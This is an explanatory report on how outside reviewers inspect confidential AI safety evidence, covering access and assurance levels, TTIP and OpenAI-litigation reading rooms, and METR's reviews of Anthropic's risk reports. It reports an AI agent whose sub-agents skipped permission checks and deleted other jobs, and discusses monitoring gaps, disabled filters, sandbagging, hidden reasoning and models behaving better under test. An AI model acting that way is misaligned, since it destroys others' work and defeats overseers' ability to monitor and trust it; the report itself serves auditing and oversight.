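# Secure Access for Outside Reviewers of Confidential AI Safety Evidence

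## What outside reviewers need to see, and why developers keep it confidential

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make public claims about how safe their models are. Much of the evidence for these claims is confidential, including internal documents, test records, monitoring logs and the models themselves, and publishing it could do harm. Outside reviewers, the people or organizations who examine this evidence without working for the developer, need a way to inspect it without spreading it. Several arrangements for this exist, some from older fields such as company mergers and arms control, and others new.

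A developer might claim that "our monitoring covers all internal use of this model". Monitoring here means a program, usually another AI model, that scans records of what a model did for the company's own staff and flags anything suspicious for a person to check. A reviewer would first have to establish what "covers" means, since the monitor could scan every record or one in a thousand. She would then need a list of every route by which employees, contractors and automated agents reach the model, and the share of traffic that the monitor samples on each. To find traffic missing from the list, she would need records of computing use from a source other than the monitor. She would also want a batch of records that the monitor passed as harmless, to see what it misses, and an hour with an engineer who knows how people switch the monitor off.

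Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published part of this. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's monitoring covered every record on some internal routes and a small fraction of one percent on others. One employee, whose AI use was not logged at all, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Even a flawless audit of the monitoring records would have missed the incident, because there were no records of these agents.

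Anthropic disclosed the incident but described the specific weaknesses of its monitoring only in the unredacted text, to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

### Four kinds of confidential evidence

Documents are the easiest kind of evidence to hand over. They include full risk reports (a developer's written arguments, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose), incident reports, board minutes and records of who approved a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists more than thirty sources that a reviewer might draw on, including casual conversations with employees. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic shared an internal review of its risk report, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and the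 questions from a staff survey on model use.

In its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacts passages before publication if they would raise the risk of misuse, or if they would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Both reasons are plausible, but an ordinary reader can't test either. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has one entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". The August report lists ten controls that protect the company's models from theft and withholds caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. Part of an outside reviewer's job is therefore to read the missing passages and judge whether they needed to be removed.

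Another kind of evidence is test data and transcripts, which include prompts, scoring rules, the model's answers, and its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Summary scores can mislead, and a reviewer with the transcripts can check whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability, it refused, or the test was poor. Transcripts can also be hazardous. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that they may contain details of specific pathogens or of weaknesses in a safeguard. Raw reasoning also has commercial value because a rival can train its own model on it, a practice known as distillation, so Anthropic gives its customers summaries instead. Developers can still share the raw version with a reviewer under agreed terms, and four did so for METR's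 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Reviewers need access to live systems and staff knowledge because documents describe only how a safeguard ought to work. For nearly a year, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests were off for about 50,000 people who worked for outside data vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. A reviewer given only the policy and the log of flagged requests would have read about a filter, found the log blank, and had no reason to suspect a fault. One test request through a vendor's account would probably have exposed it.

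Disclosure at this depth reveals where the safeguards are weak, including the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, the accounts exempt from it, and the faults not yet fixed. Evaluators who work for several developers could also carry know-how from one to another without intending to, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the last kind and the most dangerous to leak. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and benefit from research the developer paid for. Reviewers seldom need a copy, because a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and provide an interface through which reviewers test the model or measure what happens inside it as it runs.

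The reasons for confidentiality limit even reviews that developers want. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, endorses outside checks that re-run a company's own tests. But it acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that exact repetition may be infeasible when the techniques rely on sensitive intellectual property or on infrastructure that the company cannot securely share.

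The security risks listed by Charnock and colleagues also include damage to a developer's reputation if worrying behaviour by a model became public. This seems to be a different kind of risk, because a leaked filter threshold helps attackers, whereas a leaked bad test result may well serve the public. Someone reading a redacted report cannot tell which kind of information was removed.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

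Evaluators, the outside reviewers who also test models, classify their access by how much of the model they can see. The terms for these levels come from older software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them. The paper also uses a fourth term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to everything around the model: code, documentation, data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests.

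Charnock and colleagues combined these ideas into three access levels, each of which includes access to the model, information about it, and time to work.

Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model before release, read its chain of thought, switch off the filters and try a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The developer supplies the standing instructions it gives the model and a list of safeguards, and states its internal results without supporting evidence. An evaluator can use this access to establish whether the model will help with a known type of cyberattack when asked in the usual ways, but cannot rule out a hidden trigger that would make the model misbehave, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

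At Access Level 2 (grey-box access with substantial information), the evaluator can also train the model further on data she chooses, see the probabilities behind each word of output and read the filters' responses. She also gets a detailed description of the developer's test methods. With this access, she can test how much dangerous help the model would give if an attacker trained away its refusals. She still cannot look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

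Access Level 3 gives an evaluator white-box access and comprehensive information, including the model's internal activity as it runs, full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and the company's rules on which employees may use what. She can look for sandbagging directly and check whether the published results match the complete record or include only the favorable parts. She cannot determine from access to one model whether the company has another that it did not show her.

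She also can't settle the monitoring claim. The rules on employee access would show her who may use the model, but the unlogged employee shows how far practice can differ from its description. Checking the claim depends almost entirely on outside-the-box access, so a developer could give an evaluator full access to a model's internals without helping her check it.

Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 access clearly feasible for developers and unlikely to pose significant security risks. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though such methods had uncovered hidden behaviour in openly available models. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Time was often a tighter limit than access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate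 for most model evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had less than a week.

Researchers define levels of access differently, so a company's announcement of "grey-box access" is less informative than a list of what the evaluator received. Charnock and colleagues place the raw chain of thought at Level 1. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three levels but place it at Level 2, and they also rate the security risk of each type of access. Brundage and colleagues define white-box access to include the weights and the training data.

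### Frontier AI auditing and its levels of assurance

Outside reviewers need access so that they can audit developers. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition includes evaluation because a company that claims almost nothing would otherwise pass easily. Both parts require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

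The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far others should trust a reviewer's conclusion. They are separate from access levels, which describe what the reviewer is given.

- AAL-1, limited assurance: over a few weeks or months the auditor tests one system, reads a small set of internal documents and takes the company's statements largely at face value.
- AAL-2, moderate assurance: over some months at least, the auditor works with grey-box access, unredacted safety arguments, samples of logs and staff interviews, and relies mainly on evidence that she gathered directly.
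- AAL-3, high assurance: over several years, auditors with white-box access and the authority to examine anything follow training runs and deployments as they happen.
- AAL-4, very high assurance: several independent teams check continuously, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections, so that the conclusion holds even against a company bent on deceiving them.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it, and the two highest levels to become feasible in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

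The monitoring claim is hard to verify on this scale because of the word "all". An AAL-2 auditor samples some routes and assumes that the rest are similar, but an employee whose use isn't logged breaks that assumption. An interview might reveal the gap, but only if the person interviewed knows of it. AAL-3 adds compute accounting, which reconciles the computing power a company used with the purposes it declared. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 can find undisclosed major training runs, but that only AAL-4 can find small hidden jobs. A handful of stray agents is a small job. If a developer instead claimed to monitor "most" internal use and published the share for each route, reviewers could check that claim with methods they already have.

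### The arrangements, and what to ask of each

Six arrangements let outsiders reach confidential evidence while the developer, or a government, limits how far it travels.

- Reading room: a supervised place, physical or virtual, where reviewers can read documents but cannot copy them or take them away.
- Clean team: a small named group whose members may see secrets and may not pass them to colleagues who could exploit them.
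- Embedded evaluator: an outside evaluator who works for weeks or months inside a developer, usually on its premises and machines, in some cases with access comparable to that of its own researchers.
- Security-cleared reviewer: a person whom a government has vetted and allowed to see classified information.
- Confidential filing: a document that a developer gives to a regulator and that the regulator does not publish in full.
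- Secure enclave: hardware-isolated computing that can process data without making it readable from outside.

The enclave relies on hardware to keep evidence confidential, while the other methods rely mostly on people, contracts and locked doors. In practice the methods overlap. For example, an embedded evaluator may well work in a reading room.

The same five questions apply to every case. The first is what the reviewer sees, since a room full of documents would not have revealed the filters that were off. The second is who controls the setting. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of a review, and they want test environments in which the developer cannot watch the tests. The third is what the reviewer may publish, and whether the developer can strike out a finding it dislikes. The fourth is what new exposure the review creates,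 since each added person, account and laptop is another way for a secret to get out. The fifth is how much the arrangement requires in reviewer's fees and in the time of the developer's own staff, who have to set up the safeguards and supervise the visit. Charnock and colleagues suspect that the few employees who know how to do this may have no time to spare.

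## Supervised reading rooms for treaty texts and AI training data

In 2015 and 2016, politicians read the draft of a trade treaty between the European Union and the United States in supervised reading rooms. Since 2024, lawyers and their experts have used a more elaborate version of these rooms to search OpenAI's training data.

### The TTIP reading rooms

The EU and the US began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) treaty in 2013. They most closely guarded the consolidated texts, each of which combined both sides' proposals for a chapter. The US does not publish its negotiating proposals and had asked the EU to keep them confidential.

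According to *TTIP negotiating documents and access* (2016), by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), only the leading members of the Parliament's trade committee and a few colleagues could read the TTIP negotiating texts until December 2015, when all members gained access. Under the Parliament's *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* (2015), a member took a security briefing and then booked a slot of up to two hours. The room had two seats but normally held one reader, and a staff member stayed for the whole visit. Readers could make handwritten notes on watermarked paper supplied by staff and take them away.

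National parliaments had been asking for access too. IISD's *European Commission gives in to pressures for increased transparency of TTIP texts* (2016) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, announced reading rooms in all 28 capitals in December 2015. Under the rules in the Council of the European Union's *Improving access of Member States to certain classified documents* (2015), only officials of the European Commission and of central governments, and members of national parliaments who needed to know the text for their work, could see the consolidated texts. Each country could offer watermarked paper copies, offline computers with disabled USB ports, or both. A security officer checked each visitor's identity, had them leave their phones in a locker, recorded what they read and when they came and went, and stayed in the room. Visitors could take handwritten notes home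 if they did not amount to a copy. The US agreed to this only on a trial basis, and it could withdraw its texts from any or all of the rooms after a leak.

The German room opened on 1 February 2016 to members of the government and both houses of parliament, as DW, the German broadcaster, reported. It was open twice a day for two hours, and readers could not copy quotations into their notes, according to Correctiv's *35 square meters of transparency* (2016).

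Katja Kipping, a member of the German parliament, went on the second day. *What I didn't read in the TTIP reading room* describes how she had two hours for about 300 pages, or 24 seconds a page. The texts were in legal English, and the room had dictionaries but no internet connection. She could not bring an expert, even one with a security clearance. To show why that mattered, she used a phrase from a separate insider account of the talks, which said the US had promised not to restrict "science-based regulations" in the EU. The US does not consider much of the EU's food safety law to be science-based, so the promise covers less than it appears to. A trade lawyer would notice this, but most members of parliament probably would not.

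Kipping could not reveal what she had read, so she published an account of what she had *not* read. She wrote that she had read nothing to support the economy minister's claim that small and medium-sized companies would particularly benefit. This let her pass on a conclusion without breaking the rules, but her readers could not check it.

On 2 May 2016, three months after the German room opened, Greenpeace Netherlands (2016) published 248 pages of the secret texts. Other TTIP papers had leaked before, but these were the first to reveal the American position, on 13 chapters (Alemanno, 2017, *What the TTIP Leaks Mean for the On–going Negotiations and Future Agreement?*). The EU's chief negotiator told reporters that the EU's positions were already well known, but that the American ones were not necessarily so (Statewatch, 2016).

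Someone had marked the documents so that investigators could identify individual copies. Kipping had suspected this in Berlin, where the texts were full of misspellings such as "teh" and "andd". Greenpeace Netherlands retyped the documents without the identifying marks.

Greenpeace did not name its source, so the leak may not have come from the reading rooms. Greenpeace kept the original layout when it retyped the texts, which suggests that the source had whole copies rather than a visitor's notes. A visitor writing by hand at 25 words a minute could copy about 3,000 words in a two-hour visit, and would have needed dozens of visits to reproduce 248 pages. Negotiators, officials and security officers also handled the texts, under different rules from the visitors.

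The TTIP reading rooms remained open to national parliaments after the leak, according to EPRS's *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (July 2016).

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data and code

The New York Times, other newspapers and several groups of authors have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. To prove their claims, they wanted to find their own works in OpenAI's training data, and OpenAI let them inspect it in person.

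The authors agreed terms first, in September 2024. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that their lawyers and experts would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer with no internet or network access. The newspapers' full terms are public in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), which a judge approved on 4 October. An inspection under these terms runs as follows.

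1. Each reviewer signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the newspapers give OpenAI that person's name at least five business days before the first visit.
2. The newspapers give five days' notice of an inspection. If they want extra software or files on the computer, they supply these seven days ahead at their own expense, and OpenAI can refuse only on reasonable grounds.
3. Reviewers arrive during office hours, show photo identification, sign a log and leave every phone, camera, computer and drive outside the room.
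4. They work on a secured laptop that connects to one other machine, the host computer with the training data. They can search it and run their own programs, overnight if they give notice.
5. They take notes on a separate computer. They may record statistics, such as the number of matches or the size of a file, but may not copy any of the training data. At the end of the day they copy the notes to a drive while OpenAI's side watches.
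6. OpenAI may watch the reviewers from outside the room, and only to prevent copying. It provides a second room nearby, unmonitored and with internet access, where they can talk and make calls.
7. To take an extract away, reviewers save it in a "Print Request" folder with its exact location in the data. OpenAI has seven business days to hand over numbered pages or to object that the request is excessive. If the two sides cannot agree, the judge decides.

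The arrangements for source code are stricter. The court's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which governs the New York authors' suits, requires the code to be kept on computers with no network connection. Reviewers may write down the names of functions and variables, but not lines of code. They may print a reasonable amount for court papers, up to 50 consecutive pages, and must keep the printouts locked up and log everyone who inspects them. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order may be punished for contempt of court.

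Besides the outside lawyers, each side may show the code to no more than three outside experts. It must first investigate whether each expert has ever worked or consulted for a direct competitor of OpenAI, or been an OpenAI employee. The order defines a competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. An expert with such a history can still take part if the other side receives an explanation and does not ask the judge within ten days to prevent it. In safety reviews, such a rule would exclude many of the people best able to read the evidence until the developer agreed to an exception.

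The court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) allows each newspaper to name up to five in-house lawyers to see most of the highly confidential material. These lawyers may not take part in competitive or editorial decisions.

### The lost search results

In a joint letter to the judge on 1 November 2024, The New York Times and its co-plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of their inspection of OpenAI's training data, each of which cut off access or stopped a running search. They said they had already spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of their works, but did not know how many remained. They asked the judge to make OpenAI identify the works itself.

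OpenAI gave a different account in the same letter. It said it had arranged several hundred terabytes of text for the newspapers' exclusive use and installed hundreds of software tools at their request. According to OpenAI, the newspapers' consultants had overloaded the system with malformed searches, and the disruptions stopped once they managed their use of the machine better. The company also said that inspections by other plaintiffs had gone smoothly, that the data had been ready since June, and that the newspapers had finally agreed to much the same protocol it had offered months earlier.

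On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) used for the inspection. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports that the newspapers' lawyers told the judge in a letter they had no reason to believe this was deliberate. By then, the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure, and the newspapers told the court they had to redo weeks of work at significant cost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*.

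OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024) reports that by 27 November both sides had briefed the judge on whether OpenAI had deleted the evidence or only reformatted it in a way that let the newspapers rerun their searches. No ruling on the loss itself seems to have followed.

The inspection rules made such an accident more damaging. Reviewers could leave with their notes and counts of matches, but any result that contained training data had to stay on OpenAI's machine unless OpenAI approved a print request. So the newspapers depended on the company they were suing to preserve much of their own work. A safety reviewer in the same position should ask for a sealed backup that neither side can alter alone.

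### How the inspections have gone since

The court still keeps source code in the room, but the parties and judges have tried other methods for large datasets. In early 2025, a judge in one of the suits brought by authors ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete dataset, with an updated security protocol to guard against theft (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce*, 2025).

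The newspapers also wanted records of ChatGPT conversations, to see whether the model reproduced their articles. Under a protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, OpenAI draws two samples of five million records each, does its best to anonymise them and runs the keyword searches. This exposes less data but leaves the searching to the company under examination.

A dispute over a larger sample of 20 million records ended differently. In a letter to the judge on 14 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it had offered weeks earlier to find the potentially relevant conversations, partly by matching runs of words, and make those available. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and a second judge upheld the order. According to National Law Review, several safeguards together led to this outcome: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of records, OpenAI had removed identifying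 details, and a protective order already covered the recipients. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs and postponed a decision on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Conversation records raise concerns about users' privacy more than about trade secrets, so the comparison with training data is imperfect. Still, the courts have let the other side have a copy when a question required statistical work on millions of records.

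### What a reading room protects and what it costs the reader

A reading room is good at preventing bulk copying. A reviewer without a drive or a network connection can take data out only by memorising it or writing it down, and nobody can do that with several hundred terabytes. Supervision and a visitors' log also make a careless leak less likely.

The room protects short secrets much less effectively. Without notes or a camera, a reviewer can remember that a filter ignores requests below a certain score, or that one group of accounts is exempt from it. The TTIP rules limited what notes could contain but included no step for the officer to read them. The main deterrents for a determined leaker are the penalty and the chance of being caught, and Greenpeace showed how a publisher can reduce that chance by retyping the documents. A 200-page risk report may contain only a few dozen sentences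 that would help an attacker, so it gains less from a reading room than a training dataset does.

How much a reading room hinders its readers depends on which tools the host allows. The TTIP rooms allowed almost none. Kipping could not look up a legal term online or ask a colleague, and Common Dreams (2016) notes that readers were forbidden to discuss the content afterwards. OpenAI's protocol allowed searches, calculations and teams of experts with a private room to confer in, but the newspapers could search only as fast as OpenAI's system allowed and only with the software it supported.

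In both cases, the owner of the secrets had a large say in the conditions. The newspapers could take a refusal to a judge, but a member of parliament who wanted to bring a lawyer into the TTIP reading room could not. A reviewer also has no judge to turn to when a developer has agreed to a safety review voluntarily. She has to negotiate the tools she can use before she arrives, because she will have little leverage once she is there.

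### Two days with an unredacted risk report

Suppose a developer lets an outside reviewer spend two days in a reading room with its 200-page unredacted risk report. At seven working hours a day, she has about four minutes a page, ten times what Kipping had, if she reads everything once and takes no notes. She should ask in advance for three things that would expose no further confidential information: the published version of the report, the developer's safety policy, and a searchable copy of the unredacted report on an offline computer with a spreadsheet program.

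She could spend the first day reading the unredacted report straight through alongside the published version, marking what each redaction hides and whether the stated reason fits. On the second day she could trace the main conclusions back to their evidence. The table lists some claims such a report might contain.

| Claim | What she can check by reading | What else she would need |
|---|---|---|
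| The redactions hide only dangerous or commercially sensitive details | Nearly everything, by comparing the two versions | A specialist's opinion on a few passages |
| The report addresses every risk in the developer's safety policy | Everything | Nothing |
| The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | Whether the described tests support the conclusion | Transcripts, and tests of her own |
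| Filters block nearly all dangerous requests | How the developer measured this, and any exceptions it admits | Test requests through several types of account |
| Monitoring covers all internal use | Whether the full text admits gaps that the public text omits | Computing records and staff interviews |
| Employees have seen no large speed-up in research | Whether the survey asked sensible questions | The raw answers, and interviews |
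| Attackers could not steal the model weights | Which protections the developer describes | An inspection and simulated attacks |

She can settle the first two claims by reading because they are about documents. The other claims concern the model, the staff or the computer systems, and reading is more likely to reveal faults in these than to confirm that there are none. A footnote admitting to an unmonitored route would be enough to refute the claim about monitoring, but finding no such footnote would be only weak evidence for it.

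A reviewer can find some faults in a report with simple arithmetic. For example, the report might state that a model failed a dangerous task in all 20 attempts and conclude that it cannot do the task. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^20, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 14%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven. The reviewer can write that in her notes without quoting anything secret. She would need the transcripts, not just the report, to check whether the testers gave the model good instructions and enough time.

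Her two days would be more productive if an employee who knew the tests joined her for the last two hours. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises, as in a pilot OpenAI has run, can also run a test when they doubt a passage. She should also agree beforehand on what she may publish. A statement such as "four of the redactions hide weak evidence rather than security details" would inform the public without harming the developer's security, but a confidentiality rule like the one Kipping signed could forbid it.

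### Virtual data rooms

A virtual data room is a website where approved readers can view documents but not download or print them. It usually stamps each page with the reader's name and records who opened what. Its main advantages are more time and wider expertise. A reviewer could read the 200 pages over a month instead of two days and return to a passage after talking to a colleague who also has access. Specialists in other countries could take part without each needing a flight or a supervisor. BEUC (2014), the European consumer organisation, made a similar argument about TTIP when it asked the Commission to replace its physical room in Brussels with a secure online tool, so that members of an advisory group and their experts could read the texts and suggest changes.

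The Commission had been sending electronic reports on the negotiations to member states, some of which put them in their national parliaments' databases, where hundreds of people could open them. After a series of leaks, it told governments in July 2015 that they would have to read the reports in Brussels, according to The Independent's *TTIP controversy*. The reports were ordinary files without a data room's controls, so a modern system would have prevented some of the spread. It would not have stopped a reader from photographing the screen, or from retyping the text to leave out a name stamped on the page.

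A virtual room is also most vulnerable at the login rather than the door. An attacker who steals a reviewer's password or takes over her laptop can read everything she can, from anywhere, and the host cannot see who is at the screen. A developer that runs the room can also use the access log to see which pages a reviewer returns to and prepare its answers accordingly. An independent host would remove that advantage, but one more organisation would then hold the documents.

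Anthropic has sent unredacted risk reports to METR, which gives the reviewer more access than either a virtual or a supervised reading room. A developer unwilling to do that could put the pages on test methods, reasoning and staff surveys in a virtual room for several weeks, and keep the passages on filter thresholds and unfixed faults for a supervised visit. The reviewer would then have read most of the report before the visit, and would have two days for the pages most useful to an attacker.

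## METR's reviews of Anthropic's unredacted risk reports

Anthropic shared its unredacted drafts with a small team at METR, a non-profit, and the two sides discussed them in a joint Slack channel. METR has published reviews of three documents:

- October 2025: a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1
- March 2026: a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6
- May 2026: the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

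Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean harmful actions, such as tampering with safety research, that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The section on automated R&D covers the danger that a model could take over researchers' work in AI or another risky field.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's safety policy would require such a report only for more capable future models, and that they wrote this one early to try out a process for checking it.

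### Questions, answers and one interview

The first review took about ten weeks. According to the appendix of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared the full draft and its proposed redactions with a few METR staff, who were only later able to discuss them with the rest of METR's core staff. Anthropic also supplied sample data from its alignment tests, internal evidence that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. An internal review is especially useful to outside reviewers because the people who write it know the company's systems and can point to weaknesses that outsiders would not think to look for.

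METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its analysis depended on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential to the assessment. Confirming this second assumption while knowing of such information would be a false statement, whereas merely failing to mention the information could be an oversight. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read them.

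To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published its review, and it found no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence. If one knowledgeable employee in five would have contradicted an answer, interviewing one at random would miss the problem 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

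Written follow-up questions were more productive. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

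Anthropic (2025) acknowledges in the published report that internal miscommunications about this became clear only through METR's questions. It adds that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices. METR probably could not have found this error by reading the draft more closely, because Anthropic had apparently misunderstood its own training process.

METR could not directly verify other answers, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" it had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A modest increase would suggest that experience with the earlier model was a good guide to the new one. Anthropic explained some of its method for estimating the increase.

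### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions in the pilot report were small and covered details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors and would do little for transparency or safety. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred.

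METR recommended a public summary of the redacted text that explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR said these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. The final report gives some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4, and says that the private version contains a rough estimate of the increase in effective compute. Public readers can therefore tell that METR's agreement about Opus 4.1 rests partly on facts they cannot see.

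Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 explains each redaction in a footnote. The footnotes cite intellectual property for a passage comparing the model with its predecessor, and public safety for a passage on a rule that a second employee must approve access to the model weights.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions and corrects the reasons Anthropic gave for two of them. One passage withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The passage withheld for public safety also concerned the company's operational security. METR thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside, but it otherwise accepted the redactions and said the hidden text did not greatly affect its conclusions. These corrections are small, but a developer has a reason to label redactions carefully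 if it expects an outsider to check the labels.

Reviewing redactions doesn't cover evidence that a developer never put in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have published the answers. The automated-R&D section had no redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. The number of redactions therefore doesn't reliably show how much evidence is confidential.

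METR partly filled this gap by labelling objections it had resolved with Anthropic in private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR objected that the company had not analysed why. Anthropic then explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. The public knows that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was.

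A review can make a withheld fact public. Anthropic used a Claude model to scan its training tasks for ones that might encourage a model to seek power, and reported that the scan had failed on a small minority of them. METR gives the figure as 4% and says that Anthropic's staff had done a basic manual check of those tasks. This reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its published experiments had methodological problems, and METR therefore thought uncaught problems in the others slightly more likely.

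### METR's verdicts

METR graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection casts meaningful doubt on a particular claim, while a critical one is serious enough to affect the report's main conclusion. None of the published reviews contains a critical objection.

METR agreed with the pilot report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted the claim but thought it left out simple reasoning, which a model might do without writing anything down. METR considered Opus 4 unlikely to reason about bad goals in this way, partly because its abilities were limited.

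For Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but raised two major objections. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic had not investigated this enough to place so much weight on good test results. Anthropic also had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do by itself. METR rated its view as "uncertain" on one of the four central claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

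METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model before METR finished its review. A review on that schedule cannot inform the decision to release a model, and a reviewer working before release would not have evidence from public use.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was harsher, concluding that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% would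 have given the same answer as those who put it at zero.

The framing may also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the survey's opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule a capability threshold in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave more worrying answers at first. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

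METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be accurate for all three reviews, but would omit that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion in one of them.

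### What changed between the original and updated reviews

In each case METR showed Anthropic a draft, Anthropic revised its report or planned to, and METR updated its review.

| Document | Change in METR's objections | Is the earlier review public? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | From 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant | No |
| Opus 4.6 report | 6 minor and 2 significant removed | Yes |
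| Automated-R&D section | 1 minor and 1 significant removed | Yes |

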